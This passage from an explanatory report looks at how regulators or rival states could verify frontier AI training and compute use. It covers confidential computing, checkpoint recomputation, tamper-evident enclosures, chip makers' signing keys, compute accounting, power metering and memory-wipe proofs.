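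Engineers also lose some of the tools they use to find faults. When a run slows down or its results look wrong, they can normally log in to a server and inspect its memory, but confidential computing is meant to block this kind of access. According to NVIDIA, administrators of the host machine can't use debugging tools to see the contents of a protected job. The developer could build approved diagnostic programs into the protected software and limit what those programs send out. For faults these programs can't explain, the developer could restart a server in an open mode, and the regulator would treat any work from that server as uncertified until it attests again. But some faults appear only when thousands of servers are working together, and testing one server in open mode may not reproduce them.

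There is little public evidence of how much such restrictions reduce engineers' productivity. In 2026 Anthropic built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May, after initial discussions, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had run jobs in prototype environments to measure the effect on productivity and planned to run some inference systems in isolation soon. It hasn't published the results.

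### More storage means a smaller trusted cluster

If the regulator wants to re-run parts of the training, the developer has to store checkpoints. A common training method uses 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working weight, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model therefore takes up 14 TB, and 100 checkpoints take up 1,400 TB.

That is a small amount of storage for a data centre, but 100 checkpoints are too few for checking by sample because each segment between them would contain almost 22 hours of work by 100,000 GPUs. The table shows how the number of checkpoints affects the size of the trusted cluster, based on a calculation for this example rather than a published estimate. The calculation assumes that the regulator wants a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 1% of the segments, and that the trusted cluster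 has 90 days for the checks and GPUs as efficient as the developer's.

| Checkpoints | Storage | Work in one segment | GPUs needed for the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 PB | 21.6 hours on the full cluster | 95,000 |
| 10,000 | 140 PB | 13 minutes | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,400 PB | 78 seconds | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 14,000 PB | 8 seconds | 30 (but memory requires at least 175) |

The trusted cluster in the last row has a minimum size because it has to hold the whole training state. With 80 GB of memory per GPU, the 14 TB state fills 175 GPUs, leaving no room for activations. The cluster could be smaller if it checked blocks of the model separately, as AFTUNE does.

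Baker and colleagues say trusted clusters should be small, because both sides have to secure them physically. In their design, the verifier supplies and operates the machines, while the prover supervises their use and controls everything that enters or leaves. The prover may have to build a metal enclosure around the room to block radio signals, and search people for storage devices as they leave. This seems much more realistic for 300 GPUs, or about 38 servers, than for 3,000 GPUs.

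Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of traffic records for a service that answers customers would need about 1,260 PB, or roughly €22.5 million of disks. That is about what 100,000 GPUs would send if each produced 2,000 tokens a second, with 200 bytes of packaging around each token. At the same price per terabyte, storing 100,000 checkpoints would cost about €25 million. A trusted cluster of 300 GPUs would cost another $9 million at $30,000 each. Together, the checkpoint storage and the cluster would cost little more than 1% of the $3 billion that the developer's own GPUs would cost. Backup copies, buildings and staff would add to this.

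The developer would have to save a checkpoint every 78 seconds, but with failures every half hour it would want to save often anyway. At the hashing speed that Chantasantitam and colleagues measured, 12,500 servers could hash their shares of a checkpoint in about two seconds. If training paused for the hashing each time, the run would lose 2.6% of its output.

If the regulator chose its samples every day, the developer could delete that day's other checkpoints and would need storage for only about 16 PB at a time, plus the chosen segments. But the regulator could not go back to the full record later with a better test or after a tip from a whistleblower.

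### Three ways to equip existing data centres

A developer that already owns 100,000 GPUs can switch on the security features they have, add separate devices around them, or replace them.

| | Switch on existing features | Add external devices | Replace the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer installs | Confidential virtual machines, an attestation service and a key broker | Network taps, sensors and a trusted cluster | Chips with stronger security or built-in metering |
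| Who has to approve it | The chip makers sign the firmware, and the regulator accepts the measurements | Both sides vet the designs and the finished devices | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and every party that will rely on it |
| What remains unprotected | Traffic between servers, storage, and any flaws in the chips | Anything the taps and sensors don't cover | Older chips, and hardware flaws that someone finds later |
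| Readiness | On sale for recent chips | Designs and early prototypes | Several years away |

Switching on existing features is the quickest option. NVIDIA's reference design works with Kubernetes, the software that many data centres use to assign jobs to servers. Each job runs in its own virtual machine with a minimal operating system, and NVIDIA says companies don't have to rewrite their applications. The design can't stop the operator from shutting down a job or refusing to run it. A customer would notice the outage and could switch providers, but a developer might blame missing evidence on outages.

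The chips could also produce more evidence than they do now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers having individual chips save occasional snapshots of the weights, as Shavit proposed. It estimates that this is one to five years away and suggests trying it even on existing chips. H100s also have counters for their operations, which a regulator could use to check claims about compute. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these counters as the weakest form of metering against a determined cheat, because firmware can access them and NVIDIA designed them for debugging.

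Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation chips will be robust enough for treaties. External devices do not rely on these features. A gateway tap may also require far less equipment than attesting every device. At the output assumed for the storage estimate, 100,000 GPUs would send about 40 GB a second out of the data centre, which would fit on four 100-gigabit links.

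Those few taps would have to be very reliable, and nobody has yet tested the full design on hardware. The software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled 39 megabits a second, about 2,600 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. They point to existing network switches that clean up traffic at the full speed of such a link, so speed may not be a serious obstacle. The taps are meant to stop a secret job's results from leaving the building, not to stop the job from running, and they fail if the developer has another way to get the results out. So someone has to inspect the site for hidden cables and radio transmitters, and then keep watching it.

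Both sides would also have to approve the devices. Baker and colleagues suggest using one simple, open-source design everywhere. The developer would scan the devices for hidden parts, take some of them apart and oversee their manufacture. The verifier would regularly inspect a random sample for signs of tampering.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a separate "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip. These processors could issue receipts showing which data the chips processed and how. Software on the devices would have to turn a huge number of receipts into an answer to the regulator's question, such as whether a model was trained on the declared data. Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions need newly designed hardware around the chip. A developer might then have to replace its servers even if it could keep the chips.

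Replacing the chips would be the most expensive option. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. According to one study, NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. The extra circuits may need little space. One proposal for metering would add 10,000 security blocks to each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together, the blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

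Time may be a bigger obstacle than price. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, then another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If developers waited for normal upgrades, the added cost would be much smaller than $120 billion, but there would be no verified hardware for most of that time. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with methods that are closer to ready and moving to better chips later. That seems sensible, especially since external devices would still be useful if someone found a flaw in the new chips.

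### Who already uses these methods

Most existing systems protect customers' data. *OpenPcc* (2026) points out that in an ordinary private cloud, the company that runs an AI service can read everything its users send. To handle private messages or medical records, a company may want to prove that it can't read them.

According to Gloria Z, Apple (with Private Cloud Compute), WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil have systems in production that let a user's device check a server before sending it data. The companies also have to publish source code or logs of their software so that outsiders can check the measured program.

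TikTok has developed a similar system called Private Verifiable Compute. Sun and Guzzo (2026), in *Private AI*, say it aims to process sensitive data in the cloud without letting anyone, including the service provider, access it. Their summary doesn't give the number of machines or users.

Cohere, which sells access to language models, offers a product called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the model runs in a confidential virtual machine and that customers can check the evidence before sending data. Cohere uses an Intel service to verify this evidence, so on servers with Intel processors, customers rely on Intel both to make the chip and to verify its report.

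Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) published a design for confidential inference in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), but Anthropic has described a different kind of system in its own production service. Irregular says the design aims to protect both the model's weights and users' data.

In its October 2026 roadmap update, Anthropic reported a prototype that checks whether outputs from its production service come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, and the signatures have already revealed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" instead of "provable inference" because it thinks cryptographic proofs are only one of several ways to do this.

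The prototype addresses a different threat from the one a regulator faces. Anthropic's *Previous goals* explains that the company is worried about attackers who might break in and alter its models after training. Anthropic can therefore trust its own signing keys and records. A regulator would need evidence that remained convincing even if Anthropic itself had altered the model, and the roadmap doesn't describe a way for outsiders to check the signatures.

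Anthropic has not announced that it will use confidential computing for training either. In February 2026 it listed a study of using the technology throughout model research and development as a possible project, but it chose two others, the secure research environment and provable inference. It separately aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, with AI searching them for problems. These records could be used to build a training transcript if the company also committed to them in a way that outsiders could check.

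Customers of the largest AI companies may get attested services soon. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives one person's estimate of about a 70% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. This implies that at least one of the companies didn't yet offer such a service when the post was written.

### Why privacy is easier to prove than compliance

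A private AI service and a regulated data centre use much of the same technology. Gloria Z points out that an auditor would check a server in almost the same way as a user's app does now. She hopes that companies will build much of the verification infrastructure because their customers want privacy, and that regulators can then add their own checks.

But a user has to check only the machine that will receive their data. If that machine fails attestation, the app doesn't send anything. The user doesn't need to care whether the company has 10,000 other servers without any protection. A regulator does, because a forbidden training run could happen on those servers. The regulator therefore needs evidence about machines that the developer would prefer not to disclose, and about what they did at all times.

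The software also differs. A private service can run a fairly stable program and publish its code so researchers can look for mistakes, whereas frontier training code is secret and changes constantly. A privacy system can also delete a user's data as soon as it has answered, while a developer that wants to prove compliance has to keep records for months or years and protect them from theft.

Privacy and compliance can conflict. If nobody at the company can read what users send, its staff can't look for people trying to make biological weapons. Gloria Z suggests running the safety filters inside the TEE, so that every request has to pass through them without anyone reading it. The attestation report could then show that the filters were present, although outsiders would still have to test how well they worked.

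Finally, a company that offers a private service usually wants the evidence to be convincing, because it gains customers if the system works and may lose them if researchers find a hidden way around it. A state secretly breaking a treaty has the opposite incentive, along with far more money and full physical access to the machines. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. The basic technology for 15 of them was already in commercial production, but Ansari found that this readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skills. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

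## What if the chip's owner or maker cannot be trusted?

Confidential computing protects people who rent computers. Singh, introducing AMD's SEV-SNP, describes it as useful in the public cloud and wherever else "the hosting environment cannot be trusted". A typical customer worries about an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor remotely, or about a curious employee of the cloud company. The cloud company wants the protection to work. It locks the building, vets its technicians and has no reason to take its servers apart.

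A developer that wants to deceive a regulator is in a much stronger position. It owns the servers, so it can open one and pay experts to attack it for months. If the verification is for a treaty, the developer's government may help. Cankaya assumes the prover is a government that works with all of its domestic companies and has some of the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world. Such a prover could build a copy of the verification system, practise on it in secret, and attack the real system only once its method worked reliably.

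The verifier's main advantage is that this prover has to stay hidden. A covert cheat loses as soon as the verifier notices one attempt, whereas an open attacker can fail and keep trying. The verifier can therefore accept breakable hardware, as long as breaking enough of it to cheat would probably leave traces. How many chips the prover must break depends on its goal. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that evading a rule on AI development would require tampering with many chips, while extracting a powerful model from protected hardware might require only one.

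### What the chip makers exclude from their guarantees

According to SecurityWeek, physical attacks published in 2025 undermined attestation on current Intel and AMD server hardware, and on the NVIDIA GPUs that depend on it. Neither CPU maker promised a fix. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigations. AMD does claim some protection against physical attacks, but Singh lists only "offline" ones, and the 2025 research concerned data in use on a running machine.

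"Out of scope" means outside the threat model, the set of attackers that a product should resist. A maker may still repair such a flaw, but customers have no promise that it will. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different problem that also requires physical access, and AMD released fixes for it in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence.

The makers also limit what they promise about side channels, which are traces, such as timing, that can reveal secret data to an observer. *SNPeek* reports that AMD classified all the techniques in one research paper as known and out of scope, though it pointed to new protective features in its Zen 5 processors. *TDXRay* (2026) reports that Intel answered similar research by saying that programmers can protect the software inside the TEE if they follow its guidance. For a regulator, side channels mainly threaten the secrecy of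 its test questions, because a developer that hosts the test might learn something about them without forging any certificate.

NVIDIA's guarantees depend on those of the CPU makers, and a sound GPU can't make up for a failure in the CPU's protection. The H100's confidential mode requires a CPU with Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP or Arm's equivalent (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*).

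These exclusions are reasonable for a product that protects cloud customers, but they leave out attacks by the developer, the party a regulator is checking. A valid report from a server that only the developer has held therefore shows only that the developer either ran the approved software or carried out a physical attack. A domestic regulator with the power to search buildings and impose fines might still find such a report useful, since the attack takes skill and involves people who could reveal it. Rival states would also need guards, seals or other evidence.

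### Who holds the signing keys?

Even if nobody has tampered with the server, the report is only as trustworthy as the companies behind it. NVIDIA signs the GPU's firmware, certifies the key in its fuses and publishes the list of accepted measurements. Whoever controls NVIDIA's signing keys could approve firmware that reports false measurements, or certify a key that isn't inside any chip, and the regulator's checks would still pass.

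NVIDIA has strong commercial reasons not to issue false certificates, but a government could order it to, or steal the keys. Cankaya thinks states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to withstand foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". A state could refuse to rely on a vendor's certificates in a treaty without proof that any were false.

Each side's concerns depend on who made the chips and who is being checked. A Chinese agency checking an American developer that uses NVIDIA GPUs has to worry that the US government could make NVIDIA issue false certificates. An American agency checking a Chinese developer that uses the same GPUs has less reason to worry about the certificates, but the developer may fear that the chips can spy on it or shut down on command. If the developers used Chinese chips instead, the American agency would have to worry about false certificates,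 and the American developer might fear spying and shutdowns.

Chinese officials have already raised the second concern. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. The regulator referred to calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors. The dispute shows that a country buying chips can see a location-checking feature as a security threat, whether or not the H20 has a backdoor.

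Outsiders cannot easily settle such a dispute. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the only open-source component of NVIDIA's system for confidential computing on GPUs is the kernel module, which is part of the driver. Publishing the rest would help, but a published design can also contain a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency secretly weakened two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, whose specifications were public.

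A factory could also make a chip that differs from the published design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists checking a scan of a chip's layout against its design as an open research problem. Even a perfect check might miss some malicious changes. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers introduced one during manufacture without adding circuits or altering the layout, which made it nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

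### Can both sides inspect the same chip?

One response is to open the whole process to both sides. They could review an existing chip, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that a commercial design would be secure enough. Makers rush to release chips before their competitors, and most buyers can't judge a chip's security, so makers gain little from careful testing. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra (designs for security chips) and seL4 (the core of an operating system) are better starting points.

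States that distrust each other may insist on designing a new chip together. Each side would have to justify every choice to the other's experts, and a choice that nobody could explain would stand out. This should work best for software and for the logic of small processors, which mathematicians can sometimes prove correct. Physical defences are harder to judge because the science behind them is less developed.

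Both sides would then have to watch the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, resident inspectors from each bloc, and independent tests of every security processor. Chips would go to testing sites and customers at random, so that a cheat couldn't steer a tampered batch to its own data centre. Inspectors would also examine a small sample in great detail, for example one device in 1,000. The chance that the sample includes at least one of n tampered devices is:

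```
P(sampled) = 1 − 0.999^n

n = 100      10%
n = 1,000    63%
n = 3,000    95%
```

This could deter a state from tampering with a whole data centre's chips, but it offers little protection against a state that needs to tamper with only a few. It also works only if inspectors can recognise a tampered device, and the change that Cankaya describes might prevent that.

Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust for checking warheads. According to Cankaya, they failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so mutual inspection seems realistic only for a much simpler device that monitors the GPU.

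The two sides could avoid trusting a common chip by each making their own. In one design Aarne and Petrie describe, all data pass through two security processors, one from each bloc, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor then can't change the result unnoticed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the duplication might raise the added cost from 5% to 10%, or another $150 million on the developer's $3 billion of GPUs. But each bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a different output on purpose. Both sides would also still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, or put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

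In another version, which uses rivalry more directly, each bloc builds the protective enclosures for the other bloc's AI chips, so it has a strong reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie wouldn't use this approach for the security processor, because its maker could deliberately add a flaw and use it to restrict the other bloc's chips.

### Making tampering visible

An enclosure can either show that someone has opened it or react when someone does. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares several kinds of enclosure.

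| Enclosure | What happens when someone opens it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident, such as a seal watched by a camera | An inspector later finds signs of entry | The owner can use the chip until the inspector arrives |
| Secret key derived from the enclosure's own physical properties | The properties change, so the chip can't recreate the key and sign reports | Deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks |
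| Tamper-responsive | Sensors make the device erase its keys and data, or permanently disable the chip | The sensors need a battery, and a false alarm can destroy a working chip |

For checking past work, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough if inspectors visit regularly. Suppose inspectors had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a trace on each server the developer opened. Opening one server would be fairly safe, but opening all 12,500 would almost certainly lead to discovery. This assumes that the chances are independent, but a team that had practised on copies might have found a method that leaves no trace on any server.

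A promise about future work requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the chip when it detects tampering. Otherwise, the owner could openly remove the security device and keep using the chip. But false alarms would have to be extremely rare. At the rate of 0.1% a day assumed earlier for attestation, they would destroy 100 GPUs a day, worth $3 million.

It's unclear how well any enclosure would hold up against a state. The US standard for cryptographic hardware, FIPS 140, has four levels, and Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating. Nobody has publicly broken those four, although someone did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate the cost per device. Opening 100,000 enclosures would cost $10 million at $100 per chip, which a state could easily afford, but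 $1 billion at $10,000 per chip, a third of the price of the GPUs.

AI chips are also harder to enclose than the small security devices that companies already protect in this way. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. A larger enclosure makes this easier because it can fit around a standard server or rack, but the owner then can't open it for repairs. At one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have a failure about every 29 days. The developer could include spare GPUs in each rack. Petrie and Aarne think this would work better with NVIDIA's racks than with the grid layout of Google's chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

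### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) proposal puts each AI chip in a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor that observes the chip's work. Its designers want the device to replace a neutral inspector. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains that such an inspector could read everything and report only whether the developer complied, but that finding one that all the major powers trusted would be extremely difficult.

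In the most ambitious design, the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", the only path for data and instructions to reach the AI chip. The chip can then be a black box from an untrusted maker, because the interlock monitors what goes in and out. The interlock also encrypts traffic between enclosures and controls key exchange, so the guarantee processors can identify which chips are working together. They can combine their records into a single statement, for example that a model took fewer than 10^25 operations, without revealing the exact number.

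This shifts the need for trust from the GPU to a smaller, open-source processor, which both sides have a better chance of inspecting. But they still have to trust the factory that makes the processor, and its evidence is only as reliable as the enclosure around it. The processor also can't detect some kinds of misuse, because a computation that finds a flaw in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it.

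Time is another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to fall out of use at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but even if chip makers had started when the report came out in April 2025, the built-in version would not have displaced older chips before the end of 2028.

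Petrie and Aarne therefore consider replacing a part that operators can already swap, such as the network card. Other companies could make the new card, which would reduce the dependence on NVIDIA. But an owner could detach it from the GPU more easily, so the enclosure would matter even more. Changing the GPU's firmware would be faster still, but only NVIDIA could sign the new version, so the problem of the maker's keys would return.

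### A data centre that both sides guard

Petrie and Aarne mention that, at the extreme, the secure enclosure could be a whole data centre, possibly in a third country. Both sides would watch its construction, vet the equipment and post guards. The chips wouldn't have to resist someone with unlimited time to attack them, because neither side would be alone with them. If each side's guards watched the other's, the parties also wouldn't need a neutral operator.

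This is easier on a small scale because there are fewer repairs to supervise. A trusted cluster of 300 GPUs, the size estimated earlier for re-running parts of a training run, would have a hardware failure about once a week, so guards from both sides could stand beside the technician during every repair. The developer's 100,000 GPUs would have 48 failures a day, and each would give a cheat a chance to swap a part while the guards were busy.

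The developer would also have to put its weights and code in a building where a rival's staff work, and the host country could seize the site or cut off its power. The developer would lose some copies of its weights and code and a few million dollars of hardware if the site were a small cluster, but it would lose the ability to train models at all if the site were its main data centre. Guards also can't see a flaw that the chip's maker built in. Joint guarding therefore seems most suitable for the small clusters that Baker and colleagues propose for tests and recomputation, using chips from several makers if possible. The developer would keep control of its main data centre, and the verifier would need other evidence about what happened there.

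### Evidence from outside the chip

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on making processors that two rival states can both trust. In his design, network taps collect the evidence and the two sides re-run samples of the work on separate computers, with each side trusting only its own. If one side shut down the other's computer, the missing result would be noticed. To cheat undetected, it would have to take control of that computer and make it produce the same false result as its own computer.

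Both sides have to inspect only simple components, such as glass splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures, none of which contains a processor where someone could hide a program. If an inspection would destroy a part, the other side can remove it without warning, fit a replacement and take the original to a laboratory.

The design still relies on physical security. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the tap cables, radio and sound signals, and everyone who enters the building. But inspectors can search for a hidden cable as often as they like, and that is a much more ordinary task than looking for a microscopic change in a chip.

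A state also has difficulty trusting its own devices. Cankaya would have each state treat any processor it had not made domestically as untrusted, but few states can make their own, and the rest would have to depend on an ally. Even a state with its own factories would need to secure the supply of the components that turn light from a fibre into data, because these contain complex processors. Cankaya acknowledges that this takes years and expensive infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with his aim of deploying the system within weeks or months using ordinary commercial parts. He suggests combining several devices from different suppliers, so that a backdoor in one would cause a visible mismatch between them.

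This use of diverse hardware needs more testing. Cankaya cites SAFER PATH, a research system that runs a program on several untrusted processors controlled by a small trusted one. Its designers intended it for physically different processors, but their prototype used 30 identical cores on one programmable chip. Identical cores may all contain the same flaw, so the prototype doesn't show how well the method would work against a backdoor in one maker's hardware.

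Baker and colleagues are less willing to dismiss on-chip evidence. They think features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because they give the most direct view of what a chip does. But they list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems to solve first. External devices can monitor chips that companies already own, but without much more research, these devices can probably be circumvented too. Baker and colleagues would use both on-chip features and external devices, so that a cheat would have to defeat each separately.

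If each method had an 80% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, together they would have a 96% chance of catching it. They would not be independent if the same guards protected the chips and the taps, because one corrupt team could defeat both. For an agreement in the next few years, external evidence looks more promising because it doesn't require rival states to trust NVIDIA or wait for a new generation of chips. On-chip reports would still be worth collecting, since a mismatch between them and the taps would give the verifier a reason to investigate.

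### When verification hardware can switch chips off

A device that checks an AI chip can often control it as well. A flexHEG guarantee processor could block a forbidden job, or stop the chip if its owner failed to install an approved update every three months. A government could also require an operating licence, a signed permission that must be renewed for the chip to keep working.

Without expiring licences, a state that finds a violation can respond only with sanctions or other pressure, which may not work on a powerful country. Licences could also help when chips go missing. If a government claims to have lost 5,000 GPUs, others may suspect that it moved them to a secret site. Letting the licences expire would make the chips useless wherever they were.

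The same power could let a government shut down a company it disliked, or a foreign country's data centres during a crisis. Aarne and Petrie describe a further danger if chips enforce the rules automatically. One state might secretly find a way to free its own chips and then veto any change that would free everyone else's, leaving it the only state not bound by the agreement. They think even the possibility could make such an agreement unacceptable to major powers. If the devices only verify compliance, a state that catches another cheating can abandon the limits at once.

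Several safeguards could reduce the risk of abuse:

- Several states have to approve every change to the rules.
- Small clusters and previously approved jobs can always run, whatever the later rules say.
- The controls apply only to specialised AI chips, never to phones or personal computers.
- The circuit that reacts to tampering is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

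It is hard to choose who should issue licences. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that a chip stops only if all of them refuse. That protects a country from its rivals, but a major state that breaks the agreement could license its own chips. If all of these states had to sign each licence, a state couldn't do this, but any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing.

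Aarne and Petrie argue that devices used only for verification give governments little new power, because the owner always knows what the device is proving and can refuse. In practice, a company may find it hard to refuse if it needs the proof to sell its services or buy more chips. A guarantee processor can also verify or enforce depending on its firmware, so the owner has to trust the people who sign the updates to keep it limited to verification. A passive splitter on a cable is safer in this respect because it only copies light, and no update can make it block anything. The traffic-cleaning devices that Cankaya and colleagues add to their taps lack this advantage because the data have to pass through them.

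## How would a verifier know that nothing was left out?

A developer could give the regulator only genuine certificates and still have trained a second model without any, either in spare time on chips the regulator knows about or at a site it doesn't know about. This is possible even if the chips are sound and nobody has stolen a signing key.

The regulator can check known chips with compute accounting, which compares the declared work with all the work those chips could have done. It has to find unknown chips by looking for the chips themselves, the buildings that house them, or people who know about them.

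### Adding up the work of known chips

Take 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Real jobs don't reach the top speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The share that a job does reach is called its utilisation. Over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the chips could do this much work:

```
at top speed:         10,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million  =  7.8 × 10^25 operations
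at 40% utilisation:   0.40 × 7.8 × 10^25            =  3.1 × 10^25 operations
```

Even if the declared jobs also add up to 3.1 × 10^25 operations, the regulator can't be sure that nothing is missing, because it doesn't know that utilisation was 40%. Suppose honest developers achieve anything from 35% to 45%. A dishonest developer whose software reaches 45% could claim 35% and declare 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Its chips would finish the declared jobs in 70 days and could use the other 20 for a secret job of nearly 8 × 10^24 operations, more than three-quarters of the EU's threshold.

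The unexplained amount grows with the number of chips:

| Range of honest utilisation | Unexplained operations, 10,000 chips | Unexplained operations, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 35% to 45% | 7.8 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| 38% to 42% | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 39.5% to 40.5% | 7.8 × 10^23 | 7.8 × 10^24 |

To rule out a secret run of 10^25 operations on 100,000 chips, the regulator would have to narrow the range of possible utilisation to about one percentage point. That is difficult because, according to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software.

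One proposal is for the regulator to assume that the developer ran every declared job efficiently. The regulator then compares the hours the chips were active with the hours an efficient developer would have needed for those jobs. In one example, 2.7 × 10^25 operations at 45% utilisation take 16.8 million chip-hours. The chips were active for 21.6 million, so the developer has to explain the other 4.8 million.

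An honest developer with slow software would have the same gap. The regulator could help speed up the software, but between rival states that would mean giving technology to a competitor. A developer might also gain hidden capacity by discovering a faster method than the regulator thinks possible.

### Measuring what the chips did

A secure log from every chip would remove most of the guesswork, because the regulator could see what each chip was doing each hour. The log would have to include idle time and be impossible for the developer to switch off. Today's chips can't guarantee such a log against a determined owner, so researchers have also looked for measurements that can be taken from outside the chip.

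Power is the most obvious one. A meter on each server's electricity supply shows when its chips were working. In principle it can also show how much work they did:

```
operations  =  energy used  ×  operations per unit of energy
```

The second factor is hard to determine because it depends on the number format, how much data the chip moves, its clock speed and its temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could model the relationship fairly precisely for a known type of job, but the same power reading may fit several types of job.

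They give an example of how a developer could exploit this. Suppose one server's readings fit either 100 units of job A or 200 units of job B, while another's fit either 200 units of A or 100 of B. The developer declares 100 units of each job, which fits the readings, but the first server actually did 200 units of B and the second did 200 of A. The declaration leaves out half of the work. To prevent this, the regulator can require the developer to assign each job to the servers that do it most efficiently.

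Training raises a further problem because chips often repeat calculations, which can be quicker than fetching stored results. In each training step, the forward pass takes about one unit of work and calculating the gradients takes about two. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, the step takes four units instead of three. A developer could claim to repeat it, store the results instead, and use a quarter of the measured operations for something else. The regulator could limit how much repetition a developer may claim, but a strict limit would slow down training for honest developers.

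Alternatively, the regulator could compare the whole pattern of power use over time with the pattern it expects from the declared job. It could get this expected pattern by running the job on similar machines. Nobody has established whether a developer could complete a job in fewer chip-hours while keeping the same pattern.

More detailed metering leaves less room for error but costs more to install. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre, but then the regulator has to subtract the electricity used by cooling, CPUs and network equipment. Measuring each chip separately may require changes to the server's design. In either case, inspectors have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

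### Limiting what a secret job could achieve

The regulator can accept some unexplained chip-hours if the developer can't do much with them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers limits on the connections between groups of chips especially promising. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection would be enough for answering customers but not for exchanging gradients with other groups.

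Sending gradients takes far more traffic than sending tokens. If each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes per token, the group needs to send about 1 MB per second. The gradients of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 TB in a 16-bit format, so sending them once at that rate would take about 23 days. The group could still train a smaller model on its own. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could do about 4 × 10^23 operations, or 4% of the EU's threshold.

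This method requires physical access to the data centre but no access to the developer's code. Its effectiveness depends on how much data distributed training needs, and researchers keep finding ways to reduce that amount. The method also doesn't stop the group from using an existing model for a forbidden purpose.

Network taps can make it hard to send a secret job's results out of the building, but a secret model could stay in the data centre's memory and keep training there whenever the chips are idle.

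A memory wipe would interrupt an undeclared computation. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey describes a method from Amodo Design, an engineering company. The verifier sends the developer enough random numbers to fill the memory, then asks for them back. Random numbers can't be compressed, so the developer can return them all only by storing them all, which leaves no room for anything else. This is called a proof of secure erasure, and it works even if the verifier doesn't trust the hardware. The aim is to finish in minutes rather than hours or days.

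To fill the memory of 100,000 GPUs with 80 GB each, the verifier would have to supply 8,000 TB of random numbers. Sending them into the building over four 100-gigabit links would take almost two days. If each server had its own 100-gigabit connection to a source of random numbers, filling the memory of its eight GPUs would take less than a minute. The verifier can generate the numbers from a short secret seed, so it doesn't have to store them all. The developer mustn't learn the seed, because it could then recreate the numbers instead of storing them.

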